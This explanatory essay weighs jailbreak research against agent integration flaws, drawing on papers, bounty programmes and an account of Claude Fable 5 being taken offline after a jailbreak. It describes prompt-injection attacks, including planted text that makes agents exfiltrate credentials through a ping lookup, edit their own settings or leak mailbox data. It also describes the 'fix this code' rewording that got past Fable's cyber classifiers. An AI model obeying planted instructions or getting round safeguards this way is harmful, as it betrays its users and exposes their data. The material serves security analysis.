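# Whether jailbreak research distracts from integration failures in deployed AI agents

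## Jailbreaks, prompt injection and the software around the model

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, takes in text and predicts what text should come next. Jailbreaking one means writing input that gets it to do something its developer trained or instructed it to refuse. A user might present a forbidden request as fiction, hide it in computer code, or spread it over many harmless-looking messages. The academic literature on jailbreaking is large. *SoK: Rethinking Jailbreaking in the Era of Agentic AI* (Mia, Wu and colleagues, September 2026), a survey of the field, catalogues 116 distinct jailbreak attacks and 63 defences.

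Jailbreak research began with models that only produced text for people to read. Companies now connect models to mailboxes, code and customer databases. A model connected to tools in this way is called an agent, and its output causes actions such as running code, sending mail or changing files. Agents can do damage through flaws outside the model, such as a credential left in a public file or an unnecessary permission. Critics say that researchers, companies and governments spend too much effort on jailbreaks and too little on those other flaws. Whether they are right depends on what happened in particular incidents and on what people count as a jailbreak.

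### One request through an email agent

When a sales manager asks an email agent to summarise the morning's customer mail, a good deal of ordinary software, called the harness, passes the model its inputs, runs its tool calls and returns the results.

1. The manager types her instruction.
2. The harness joins her sentence to the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), a list of available tools and any notes saved from earlier sessions. The model receives all of it as one run of text.
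3. The model outputs a line in an agreed format, which the harness recognises as a tool call: fetch the messages that arrived since midnight.
4. The harness sends that request to the mail server along with an access token, a credential that lets one program act in another service without a password. The server checks the token. It has no idea what the manager asked for.
5. The server returns the emails. The harness adds them to the running text and calls the model again.
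6. If the new output is a summary, the harness displays it. If it is another tool call, say to send a message, the harness runs that too, and the mail goes out.

The model never touches the mailbox. It produces text, and the harness turns some of that text into actions.

*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) writes the loop as *a*ₜ ~ *f*( · | *p*, *Tr*ₜ₋₁, *M*ₜ). At step *t*, the model *f* draws its next action *a* from a probability distribution that depends on the user's prompt *p*, the record *Tr* of earlier actions and their results, and the stored memory *M*. The customers' emails are part of *Tr*, and nothing in the formula gives the manager's prompt more weight than those emails.

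A jailbreak enters at step 1. Suppose the manager wants a letter that impersonates a bank and asks for passwords. The model declines, and she keeps rephrasing the request as a staff training exercise until the model complies.

A prompt injection enters at step 5. A third party plants instructions in content the agent reads, and the agent follows them against its user's interest. Siu and colleagues give an example in almost the same setting. One of the customer emails contains a sentence telling the agent to send all customer data to an outside address, and the agent sends it.

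An integration failure is a flaw in the software, permissions, credentials or configuration that connect a model to other systems. It can occur at almost any point from step 2 onward. The token may allow sending and deleting when the agent only needs to read. The harness may run every tool call without asking the manager first. Or a developer may have left the token in a file that anyone on the internet can open. A thief can then read the mailbox with an ordinary script, without using a model.

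### Who attacks whom

In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker, but the victim is harder to identify. *Beware EviLLM* (2026), a paper on attacks that make models write vulnerable code, makes this point when it contrasts jailbreaks with attacks by third parties. The people at risk are usually outsiders, such as someone who receives a fake bank letter. Sometimes the only harm is to the reputation of the company that made the model.

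Siu and colleagues split this category further. They keep "jailbreak" for requests that an agent should refuse in every context, such as one for instructions to build a biological weapon. They use "direct prompt injection" for requests that could be proper in another context. For example, a customer might tell a service agent to ignore its instructions and explain the company's secret pricing formula, which an internal auditor might properly ask about. The split is useful for designing defences, since an agent can resist one kind of attack and still be vulnerable to the other. Both count as jailbreaks below, because in both the user is trying to trick the agent.

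With a planted email, by contrast, an outsider attacks the user through the user's own agent. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) calls this indirect prompt injection and lists web pages, emails and documents as the usual carriers. The manager has done nothing wrong and may never see the email used to rob her.

An integration failure can happen without anyone writing to the model, as when a thief uses a stolen token. It can also happen when someone writes to the model without trying to trick it. Siu and colleagues describe an employee who asks an agent for everyone's salaries. The employee isn't authorized to open the personnel database, but the agent is, and it answers. Security engineers call such an agent a confused deputy, meaning a program that uses its high privileges on behalf of someone who lacks them.

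The same framework gives each of these a different formal condition. A jailbreak occurs when the user's objective *o*₀ lies outside the set *O* of objectives the agent may pursue. An indirect injection occurs when an action fails to serve the user's task and an instruction behind it came from outside the set of authenticated sources. A confused deputy occurs when the permission table contains the pair (agent, database) but not (user, database), which one can check without reading what anyone typed.

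The second half of the injection condition matters in practice because agents should follow some instructions from unauthenticated sources. A cooking agent, for example, should follow a recipe website's instruction to bake at 350°F. A filter that blocked every instruction in outside content would make the agent useless for tasks like this.

### Why prompt injection is hard to classify

One can describe the planted email's success as a fault in the model, which followed the wrong text. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why this fault is hard to fix in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025). He compares it with SQL injection, an older problem familiar to security staff, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent that with parameterised queries,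 which fix in advance which part is command and which part is data. A language model has no such boundary, because it only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the sequence so far. Developers can mark outside text as data and train the model to respect the marks, but David C thinks it very possible that no one will ever fully fix the problem.

Research by Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell on what they call role confusion supports him. They studied how models distinguish their own privileged text from text supplied by others. According to Willison's (2026) summary in *15 posts tagged “jailbreaking”*, the style of a passage mattered more than the tags marking its source. When the researchers reworded attack text so that it looked less like the model's usual format for privileged text, the average share of attacks that worked in their dataset fell from 61%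 to 10%. In one demonstration, a plain jailbreak, a user asks for a drug recipe, mentions wearing a green shirt, and appends a passage written like the model's own private reasoning, which states that policy allows such requests from people in green. The same weakness lets a stranger's email pass for an instruction, which is a fair reason to treat jailbreaks and prompt injection as one research problem.

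The same attack by planted email also looks like a fault in the system. The email could do harm only because somebody had given the agent that read it access to customer records and a way to send them out. Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", argues in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that an agent can leak private data if it has access to that data, is exposed to untrusted content and can communicate with the outside. He lists more than a dozen products in which researchers had demonstrated this kind of theft, including Microsoft 365 Copilot, Slack and ChatGPT. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the channel through which the data could be sent out, though the model could presumably still follow the planted instructions.

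David C reaches a similar conclusion. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy" and wants developers to concentrate on limits that do not depend on the model. He recommends a rule from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. For example, a stranger cannot export a company's customer list, so an agent reading a stranger's email should not be able to either.

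The way companies sort reports reflects the difficulty of classifying these failures. OpenAI's *Safety Bug Bounty*, launched in March 2026, invites outside researchers to report problems, including cases in which an attacker's text reliably hijacks a victim's agent. It runs alongside a separate bounty for security vulnerabilities and accepts problems that may not qualify as vulnerabilities. Staff can move reports between the two programmes.

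### Why the count changes the answer

Whether jailbreak research distracts from integration failures depends partly on how people classify prompt injection. The charge of distraction looks weak if prompt injection counts as a type of jailbreak, because research on making models resist manipulation then covers one of the main ways outsiders attack agents. Classifying the same incidents as integration failures leaves that research covering only users who misuse their own models, while nearly everything that threatens a company's data counts as an integration failure.

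Sources disagree on how jailbreaking relates to prompt injection. *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, the top entry in a widely used list of risks kept by the software-security organisation OWASP, treats jailbreaking as one form of prompt injection. The US standards agency NIST did much the same in a report on attacks against machine learning, which Willison called a misclassification in January 2024. Two months later, Willison (2024) complained that people kept saying "prompt injection" when they meant jailbreaking. People also use "jailbreak" loosely for anything that makes a model misbehave, whoever caused it.

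Mia and colleagues use a narrower definition, counting an injection as a jailbreak only when it bypasses an explicit safety policy, set for the model or the agent, and so causes something the policy prohibits. Their survey excludes injections that only divert the agent from its task. They also distinguish the attacker's way in (a user's prompt, a retrieved document or stored memory) from the attacker's goal. People who use the terms loosely tend to conflate the two.

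The rule is clear, but it gives odd results in the case of the sales manager's inbox. If the company has instructed the agent never to let customer records leave the firm, the planted email defeats an explicit policy and is a jailbreak. Without that instruction, the same email causing the same loss may not be a jailbreak, unless the model's training already forbids the act. Incident reports often include who planted the text but are less likely to include the agent's instructions. The attacker's identity is therefore a more workable test for sorting real cases. Under that test, a jailbreak comes from the model's own user and a prompt injection comes from a third party, so injection remains a separate category.

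Willison reports that developers who think prompt injection is another word for jailbreaking often ignore it. They assume the worst outcome is a chatbot embarrassing its maker by giving out a recipe for napalm, which they see as the maker's problem.

### Defences inside and outside the model

Model-level defences change or filter the model's outputs and decisions. Refusal training adjusts the model so that it declines certain kinds of request, often by rewarding answers that human raters prefer. A classifier is a separate program that reads the input or the output and blocks what it classifies as harmful. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are trained on examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content, and can stop an answer partway through. However, a check on the final answer can't stop an email the agent has already sent, which Mia and colleagues list among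 the limits of output filtering.

System-level defences limit the effects that any model output can have. Least privilege gives each component only the permissions its task needs, so an agent that summarises mail gets a token for reading mail but not for sending it. A sandbox is an isolated environment meant to keep a program from reaching other systems. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) builds on both and treats the model the way an operating system treats an untrusted program.

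### Two questions for every case

Two questions help compare very different incidents, namely whether each would have happened with a perfect model and whether it would have happened with correct software around the model. A perfect model here refuses whatever its developer told it to refuse, however the user phrases the request, and never acts on planted text against its user's interest. Correct software is built and configured to give the agent no more access than the task requires, keep credentials secret, and enforce those limits whatever the model outputs.

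| What happens | With a perfect model | With correct software |
|---|---|---|
| The manager talks the agent into drafting a fake bank letter and posts it herself | Prevented | Still happens |
| A planted email makes the summarising agent send out customer data | Prevented | Prevented |
| A thief finds the agent's token in a public file and uses it directly | Still happens | Prevented |
| An employee asks for all salaries and the agent, which has no rule against it, looks them up | Still happens | Prevented |

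No product on sale meets either standard. If David C is right, the perfect model may never exist. Correct software is more achievable, but how much it can prevent depends on the agent's job. An agent that only summarises doesn't need permission to send messages, but one that answers customers does, and a rule that it may reply only to the sender does not help when the sender is the attacker. The developer would also have to restrict the agent to that sender's own records while it handles the message, which is the privilege-dropping rule again. Even then, a sentence planted in the message might get the attacker a refund that the company never meant to offer.

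The second row of the table needs the most care, because either a more robust model or tighter permissions would have prevented the theft. People who want more work on either defence can accurately cite the case, so it cannot show that one kind of work distracts from the other. Choosing between them would require knowing which defence the company could have had in place at the time, what it would have cost, and how often it fails against an attacker who knows about it.

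## The argument that jailbreaks get too much attention

People who say that jailbreaks get too much attention usually make three claims. They say that most new jailbreak papers add little to what the field knows, and that nobody can secure an agent by securing only the model inside it. They also say that work on jailbreaks takes up time and money that would otherwise go to permissions, credentials and the rest of the software around the model.

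Each claim could be true without the others. Academics could publish many repetitive jailbreak papers without taking engineers away from work on access control. A company could leave its agents open to anyone with a stolen token even if every jailbreak paper were excellent. The claims also need different evidence. Reading the papers would show whether they repeat each other, and examining attacks on agents would show how far a better model helps. The claim about priorities is harder to support because it needs a record of where effort went and some reason to think that, without jailbreak research, the effort would have gone elsewhere.

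### Repetition in jailbreak papers

In *Do not write that jailbreak paper* (2025), Javier Rando, a machine-learning researcher at ETH Zurich, advises other researchers to avoid working on new jailbreaks unless they have a very good reason. He does not object to jailbreaks themselves. He treats a model's refusals as a security feature that jailbreaks test. Early attacks taught researchers that this feature fails when a user rewords the input. One of them, GCG, uses optimisation to find a string of text that, when added to a forbidden request, makes a model comply. Strings found on one model often worked on others, which surprised researchers.

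Rando thinks the field has since turned into a new ImageNet competition. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, and for years research groups competed to classify them a little more accurately than the last group had. Jailbreak researchers now compete on attack success rate, the share of attempts in a test that achieve their aim. The typical paper he describes takes a method already known to break certain models and shows that a variant does so 5% more often. Many variants just wrap a forbidden request in a new fictional scenario. He asks researchers to consider whether they will find a new vulnerability or only a better attack on an old one. To show how little the better attacks add, he notes that people testing defences still use the original GCG and not its slightly improved successors.

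*Do not write that jailbreak paper* contrasts this with the history of the buffer overflow, an attack in which a program copies more data into a block of memory than the block can hold, and the excess overwrites neighbouring memory in a way that lets the attacker run code. After a famous article explained the technique, security researchers made progress by finding new ways to exploit the flaw and building defences, rather than writing hundreds of papers on yet another overflow. One new method, return-into-libc, reuses code already on the machine, so the attacker need not supply any. The defences included stack canaries, which are marker values that reveal when something has overwritten memory, and address randomisation, which makes it hard for an attacker to predict where anything is in memory.

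The analogy with buffer overflows has a weakness, because the designers of those machines could separate code from data, and a language model has no such boundary. This only partly excuses the repetition in jailbreak research. If no complete fix exists, someone must keep checking whether new models resist known attacks, but that mostly requires rerunning old attacks rather than inventing slightly stronger ones.

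For a jailbreak paper to be worthwhile, Rando thinks researchers should break a model or defence that someone claims is robust, using requests that the model's own policy forbids. They should avoid role-play and encodings, because everyone knows those work. He also thinks beating a patch for one particular attack shows little, since patches do not remove the underlying weakness. He welcomes attacks under new conditions, such as attacks on agents or on models that take images as well as text.

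The version on ICLR Blogposts, a machine-learning conference's blog site, includes some replies. One is that researchers are bad at judging the impact of their own work, so reviewers should help. Another is that even incremental papers bring people into the field and build shared knowledge. Rando largely agrees, though he would direct those people to more promising problems. Others told him that systems are getting harder to break. He accepts this but credits most of it to companies putting models inside closed systems with many parts, and he adds that attackers have broken all of these systems in some way. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which he wrote with three co-authors, develops his worry about slow progress. It points out that researchers struggled even with toy problems, such as tiny changes to an image that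 fool a classifier. Language models pose problems that are harder to define and to solve.

Rando knows this literature well, but he does not count how many papers are repetitive. Some related evidence comes from *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025), which checked 72 papers on language models for nine methodological flaws and found at least one in every paper. The papers came from eight leading security and software-engineering conferences in 2023 and 2024, and they discussed only 15.7% of the flaws present. Researchers often failed to state exactly which version of a model they tested. The review showed that a model's robustness to jailbreaks changes with the version and with how coarsely its internal numbers are rounded to save memory, so a 5% gain in attack success may be due to the version. However, flaws were most frequent in papers about finding and repairing software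 vulnerabilities, so jailbreak researchers are not unusually careless.

I would accept, on this evidence, that many jailbreak papers add little.

However, Rando wants researchers to tackle harder questions about getting models to behave as intended. Those questions are still about the model, so the finding is not an argument for working on access tokens.

### What nobody shows the model

*AI safety is not a model property* (Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, 2024) argues that a model often cannot tell a harmful request from a harmless one, because the harmful part is not in the request. A phishing email, for example, may only tell an employee that a project deadline is near and that she should open an attachment. The damage comes from the attachment, which the attacker never shows the model. To reliably stop a model from writing such emails, developers would have to stop it from writing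 any emails, including ordinary marketing.

Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar point about disinformation. A model that refused to write anything false would still summarise true news stories for someone who planned to add misleading context. They cite research in which true but misleading posts increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false ones did.

None of these examples requires a jailbreak. The essay describes jailbreaks as potentially fixable, since it is mainly about misuse that breaks no rule. Such misuse complicates the case of the sales manager and her fake bank letter. A perfect model would refuse if she explained what she wanted, but it would have no good reason to refuse if she asked for a polite notice telling customers to confirm their details, with a gap for the link.

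Narayanan and Kapoor want most defences against misuse to be placed where an attack reaches its target. For phishing, that means email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses. They also favour monitoring accounts, because an analyst who can see hundreds of queries has far more evidence than a model judging one. These measures are outside the model, but they have little to do with how a company connects its agents. Narrowing the email agent's permissions would not protect a stranger from a phishing letter that the manager posted herself.

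The essay is less helpful than its title suggests to critics who want better integration, because Narayanan and Kapoor say it is primarily about misuse and applies "less strongly" to failures such as prompt injection. They also make an exception for material that is harmful however it is used, such as child sexual abuse material, which they want models to refuse to produce. They still see some use in model testing and alignment.

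Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or the setting where people use it, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. The disagreement is small, given the exceptions Narayanan and Kapoor already allow. In practice, much depends on whether the model has the information it needs to refuse, and an agent often has more of this information than a chatbot. If the same agent writes the phishing email and builds the fake login page, it has information about the whole scheme, although an attacker can prevent this by splitting the work between sessions.

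### The model as an untrusted component

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* makes the case for agents specifically. Fourteen researchers at universities and at companies including Google and Meta wrote the paper, and they call model robustness the dominant viewpoint in their community. They agree that training can make a model more robust, but they want designers to assume that the model will sometimes do the wrong thing anyway.

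Their reasoning starts from what computer security calls the trusted computing base, the parts of a system on which its protection depends. These parts are normally predictable. A chip that blocks code from running in a certain region of memory blocks it every time. A model trained never to do something still has some probability of doing it, which depends on the input, and the attacker chooses the input. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by the same group, describes a hypothetical checker that correctly denies unauthorised access 99% of the time. Attackers can exploit the other 1%, and someone who can send a thousand emails can fail most of the time and still get through. An abstract for that work compares building a model that is always harmless to building software that is always harmless.

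The group would rely on five established principles instead:

- Least privilege is the rule that would limit the summarising email agent to reading mail.
- Tamper resistance keeps attackers from changing the parts that enforce the rules, so an agent should not be able to edit its own list of approved commands.
- Complete mediation puts a security check on every route to an operation, including indirect ones.
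- Secure information flow means tracking where data came from and controlling where it can go.
- The human weak link is a reminder that people make mistakes and fall for tricks, which makes a user's approval a poor last defence.

These are harder to apply to agents than to ordinary software. The developer of a phone app knows what the app does and can list its permissions in advance, but an agent learns its task from the user's request. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to comment on item 745 in a project's issue tracker. The agent should be able to open that page and write in its comment box, and do nothing else in the user's account. If the user then asks for a summary of the same item, the agent needs different permissions. The software could wipe the agent's memory and work out new permissions from the new request, which is safe but makes the agent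 forget what it was doing. If the software keeps the memory, an attacker's text may already be in it and influence the new permissions.

Many rules are also hard to translate into code. "Do not share sensitive data" is clear enough to an employee, but an access-control program needs a definition of "sensitive" that covers every file. The group wants software that turns such sentences into formal rules and a way to check that both versions permit the same actions, though no automatic check can be certain because the original sentences are ambiguous.

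Software can track information flow through an agent by attaching security labels, such as "private" or "from a stranger", to the texts the model receives. Nobody can yet say which of those texts influenced a given word of the output, so the safe choice is to give the output all their labels. The labels accumulate as the agent feeds each output into its next step. Soon everything carries every label, and the software must either block nearly all the agent's actions or ignore the labels.

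### Eleven attacks on real products

As evidence, the group describes eleven attacks, each of which violated the principle of secure information flow. The table lists the other principles that the case descriptions mention. In two cases, these differ from the ones in the paper's own summary table.

| Target | What the planted text led to | Other principles broken |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | The assistant hid private data in a link, and the user's click sent it out | Least privilege, complete mediation |
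| Devin, a coding agent (ports) | The agent put its whole file system on a public web address | Least privilege |
| Devin (secrets) | The agent sent stored credentials to the attacker's server | Least privilege |
| ChatGPT for Mac | The app saved instructions as a "memory" and leaked all later conversations | Tamper resistance |
| Amp, a coding agent | The agent edited its own settings so that the attacker's code could run | Tamper resistance |
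| DeepSeek | The model produced a script that stole the victim's login token | Complete mediation |
| Command-line tools | The model produced control codes that the terminal obeyed | Complete mediation |
| ChatGPT Operator | The agent copied personal data from a logged-in site to the attacker's page | None |
| Cursor, a code editor | The agent leaked credentials from the developer's computer | Least privilege, complete mediation, tamper resistance |
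| Claude Code | The agent read secret keys and sent them out through a network command | Least privilege |
| Computer-use agents | The agent pasted a hidden command from a web page into a terminal | Least privilege, human weak link |

The mistake in the software can be small, as it was in the Claude Code attack. Anthropic had required human approval for many commands that could send data to unknown servers, but not for `ping`, which checks whether another computer is reachable. `ping` first looks up the computer's name, and that lookup can travel to a server the attacker controls. Instructions hidden in a code file told the agent to put the stolen keys into the name. By contrast, the Cursor attack worked only if the developer had already switched off the approval step.

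Either a perfect model or correct software would have stopped each of the eleven attacks, as with the planted email. The attacks therefore cannot show that system-level defences would have helped more than a better model, and the model's behaviour mattered in all of them.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls the eleven attacks representative but does not explain how the group chose them. The earlier paper presents the same eleven to illustrate the variety of vulnerabilities, which is a sensible reason for choosing examples but does not show how common each type is. According to the reference list, ten of the eleven come from blog posts by Johann Rehberger, one of the 14 co-authors, and the other, on Cursor, comes from the security company Zenity. All are demonstrations by researchers, and Rehberger's posts concern prompt injection, so it is unsurprising that every attack starts from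 planted text. The selection may weaken the group's case, since a sample of breaches at real companies might have included stolen tokens and open databases, where no improvement to the model could have helped.

The group acknowledges that its recommended defences are often incomplete. For Copilot, it suggests filtering suspicious links and asking for approval before the agent reads sensitive data, but nobody can list every safe web address. For the attack on computer-use agents, it proposes a barrier between web pages and the terminal, which would make the agent less useful and leave users to decide which text is an instruction.

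### Would a robust model be enough?

The group answers the objection that robust models make system-level controls unnecessary. It concedes that model-level defences can substantially reduce successful attacks, and that system-level controls take engineering time and make agents slower or less useful, but gives two reasons not to rely on the model alone.

The more basic reason is that instructions are ambiguous. *Position: Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, gives the example of a command to delete user data, which could be a routine reset of a test system or an attack on the live one. However well trained, a model cannot distinguish the two from the words alone. The software needs information about who gave the command, what task they authorised and what the agent has done so far.

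The other reason is that models behave inconsistently. The same model may act differently on two runs with the same input, and even without randomness, a small change to the input can still produce a forbidden action. Adding a second model as a guard helps, but attackers have built inputs that get past both. A separate program that checks each action against a fixed policy avoids this problem, provided that the policy is right and the agent cannot bypass the program.

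Some of these arguments depend more than others on the current state of the technology. Current models are inconsistent, and better training could reduce that. But even a perfect model would face ambiguous requests, like that of the employee who asks an agent for everyone's salaries. The objection therefore fails when the model lacks information about who may do what. It is stronger for planted text, which a better model could resist.

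Checking each action against a policy doesn't solve everything either. *Securing Agentic AI* (2026) also treats agent security as a systems problem, but it treats security as a property of behaviour over time. A policy might allow an agent to read the customer list and to send email, because the manager needs both. The agent could steal the list by doing one after the other, and a check that looks at single actions would miss it.

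The group favours designs that combine work on models with protections in the surrounding software, and it does not ask anyone to stop work on models. One such design is CaMeL, in which a model writes a plan as a small program and separate software runs the program while enforcing a security policy.

### Where the papers go

*Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications* (2025) describes existing research as mainly about the model itself, with most studies using jailbreaks or similar attacks. *Demystifying LLM Supply Chain Vulnerabilities in the Wild* (2025) similarly states that research has concentrated on content safety. Both statements appear in related-work sections, where authors explain why their own paper is needed, and neither is supported by a count of studies. *From LLMs to MLLMs to Agents* (2025), a survey of jailbreaks, finds that most jailbreak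 studies themselves attack ordinary chat models and neglect agents.

Hossain, Hossain and Ansari (2026), in *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models*, searched six databases, screened 743 records and kept 85 papers on agent security from 2023 to 2025. They sorted the papers by the part of the agent where the main vulnerability lies. Of the 85, 56 (about 66%) concern what they call the perception layer, which covers prompt injection, jailbreaks and other manipulated inputs. Only 4 (4.7%) concern the action layer, which covers tool misuse, code injection and sandbox escapes. Papers on attacks outnumber papers on defences by 3.9 to 1.

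The imbalance is large, but it does not measure attention to jailbreaks. Hossain and colleagues put jailbreaks in the same category as prompt injection, which is a major threat to the agents that critics want to protect. They also leave out papers on models that only chat, which include much of the jailbreak research. Their categories are based on how the attacker gets in, so all eleven attacks in the previous table would probably count as perception problems, though the researchers who collected them see failures of permissions and data flow. One reviewer did most of the sorting. A second checked 15 papers and agreed on the type of vulnerability in 94% of cases, so the counts are probably reliable within these categories.

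Hossain and colleagues call the distribution misaligned with real-world risk. Showing this would require knowing how much harm each kind of flaw causes, and incident records are a poor guide to that. Their ratings of the papers' quality support a narrower criticism. On a scale from 0 to 5, the papers averaged 4.1 for describing the threat clearly but only 2.9 for applicability to the real world.

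Other evidence is mixed. Roughly half the papers that Evertz and colleagues examined concern the security or safety of models, and the rest use models for tasks such as finding bugs, but these categories do not separate jailbreaks from integration failures. *LLM agents security duality* (2026) rates model-centred defences as well established and work on interactions between agents as exploratory. However, research on integration is not scarce. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (2026) cites 22 studies of supply chains, applications and agent components and five of the model itself, although a paper about applications would naturally cite more studies of the first kind.

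Companies pay at least some attention to integration. The *Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, says that choices about memory, tool permissions and delegation between agents can limit a vulnerability's effects or make them worse. OpenAI also offers a bounty for reports of hijacked agents. These examples show what companies recognise as a problem, but not how many staff work on it. Governments can still react strongly to a single jailbreak, as the suspension of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 showed.

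Some of the most sweeping claims come from companies with products to sell. After that suspension, grith wrote in *Mythos Proves AI Safety Can No Longer Live Inside the Model* that AI safety had for three years mostly meant making the model safer. The same page advertises grith's forthcoming product, which restricts coding agents from outside the model. TrueFoundry, which also argues that agents need more than model-level safety, sells software that controls agents' access to models and tools. The company cites a survey of 247 papers on agent security and acknowledges that the survey does not endorse its products. Their commercial interests do not make these companies wrong, but neither company measures where effort goes.

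### Whether jailbreak work displaces integration work

None of these works measures whether jailbreak research takes effort away from integration work, so the claim that it does has not been shown. Even a perfect count of papers would show only how researchers divided their output. Evidence for the claim would have to come from tracking budgets, staff time or grants and finding that integration work shrank as jailbreak work grew, or grew when people stopped working on jailbreaks.

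The argument is more plausible in some places than in others. Leading conferences accept a limited number of papers, and reviewers have limited time, so a repetitive jailbreak paper may well displace a better one. A company's security team could spend a month testing refusals when it should have been reviewing permissions. But a doctoral student who finds strings of text that break chatbots would not otherwise be fixing a hospital's access tokens. That job belongs to the hospital's engineers or its supplier, who mostly need to apply principles that are decades old.

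The careers of some leading researchers also suggest that the two kinds of work support each other. Nicholas Carlini co-authored the 2023 paper that introduced GCG, the attack that Rando praises. He also co-authored CaMeL, one of the designs that restrict what an agent can do whatever its model outputs. Three of the 14 researchers who want to treat the model as untrusted, Ashish Hooda, Jihye Choi and Somesh Jha, had earlier helped develop an attack that gets past a model and its guard together. These few researchers may not be typical, but their careers are hard to reconcile with the claim that jailbreak research simply draws researchers away from system security.

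Jailbreak research has also supplied a method for testing defences. From work on image classifiers, and then on chatbots, researchers learned that a defence can look strong against old attacks but fail against an adaptive attack, which is one designed for that particular defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Carlini and others used adaptive attacks to test defences against both jailbreaks and prompt injection. The systems-security group cites that paper and the original GCG paper as evidence that nobody should rely on the model alone. Critics who want system-level defences therefore get part of their best evidence from jailbreak research.

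## The jailbreak that took Claude Fable 5 offline

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the US government imposed controls that led the company to withdraw the model from every customer. Officials were responding to a jailbreak, though some security experts denied that it was one. The case is a strong example for critics who think jailbreaks get too much attention, at least from government.

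### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic released two versions of the same model that day. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of organisations in the Project Glasswing programme could use it, for defensive security work. Fable 5 was for everyone else. Its safeguards included training to decline dangerous requests and classifiers that blocked requests related to hacking, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones would get through, an approach it calls a safety margin.

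Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, tested Fable that week and found a way past its cyber safeguards. Amazon promptly told Anthropic, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on a call about something else, and they referred him to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent about the jailbreak but also said he was worried about the cyber capabilities of all the leading models, not only Anthropic's.

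The administration and Anthropic describe the next day differently. An official quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) said the administration spent hours trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., cited a national security threat without giving details, and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model.

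Under US export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country can count as exporting it. The order therefore covered foreign customers living in the United States and even Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Willison, who was running a script that called Fable about once a minute, lost access at 9:59 p.m. Eastern.

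### "Fix this code"

*The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, a Luta Security post by the company's founder, Katie Moussouris, describes what the Amazon researchers did. Anthropic had sent her the researchers' report and asked for her opinion. The researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable refused to review the code for security issues but complied when asked to fix it. After several manual steps, the researchers had scripts that tested the repairs.

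Anthropic adds that in one case the model produced code showing how to exploit a flaw. Security staff call such code a proof of concept and often use it to understand a flaw before repairing it. People familiar with Amazon's concerns told Axios that they centred on the model's ability to write such code (*Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*, 2026).

The two requests are hard to separate because a model has to find a flaw before it can fix it. Kahn (2026) points out in *Fix this code* that an attacker could use the same process to learn where the flaws are. A test that checks a repair can also resemble an attack, since it may have to attempt whatever the repair is supposed to prevent. The defender and the attacker differ in whose code it is and what they plan to do next, and the model can't verify either from the request. Narayanan and Kapoor's phishing email raised the same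 difficulty.

Moussouris concludes that the researchers had not bypassed anything. In her view, finding, fixing and testing is what defenders do every day, and Anthropic could not block it without making the model worse at repairing software. She has served on government cybersecurity advisory bodies and told The Atlantic, as quoted by Willison, that Anthropic was not paying her. Nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter asking the government to reverse its decision. The letter is weaker evidence about whether a bypass occurred, because Moussouris believed she was the only outside expert who had read the report.

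One way around the problem is to check the user instead of the request. Project Glasswing does this by giving vetted organisations the less restricted model. However, Moussouris expects that most organisations will never qualify, including those that most need help.

### How serious was the bypass?

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the night of the shutdown, called the jailbreak narrow. The company said it had seen a demonstration in which the technique identified a few minor, known flaws, and that other public models could find them without a bypass. In fuller tests later, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the flaws in Amazon's report. Every model it tried, including the older Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one demonstration of an exploit.

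Anthropic had an obvious commercial interest in these results, although anyone with the report and access to the same models could check them. A more important limitation is that the flaws were either public or planted. The comparison shows that Fable displayed no special ability on this code, but not what the same technique would have produced on harder code with undiscovered flaws.

The blogger thezvi, in *The Once And Future Fable #3*, proposed an experiment to test whether the bypass helped attackers. It would use real, unpatched code with a flaw that Mythos had found and exploited but Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not. Someone who did not know where the flaw was would attack the code through Fable, using Amazon's technique, while others tried with the weaker models. If the person using Fable did no better than the others, the bypass would have given an attacker nothing new.

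### The government's case

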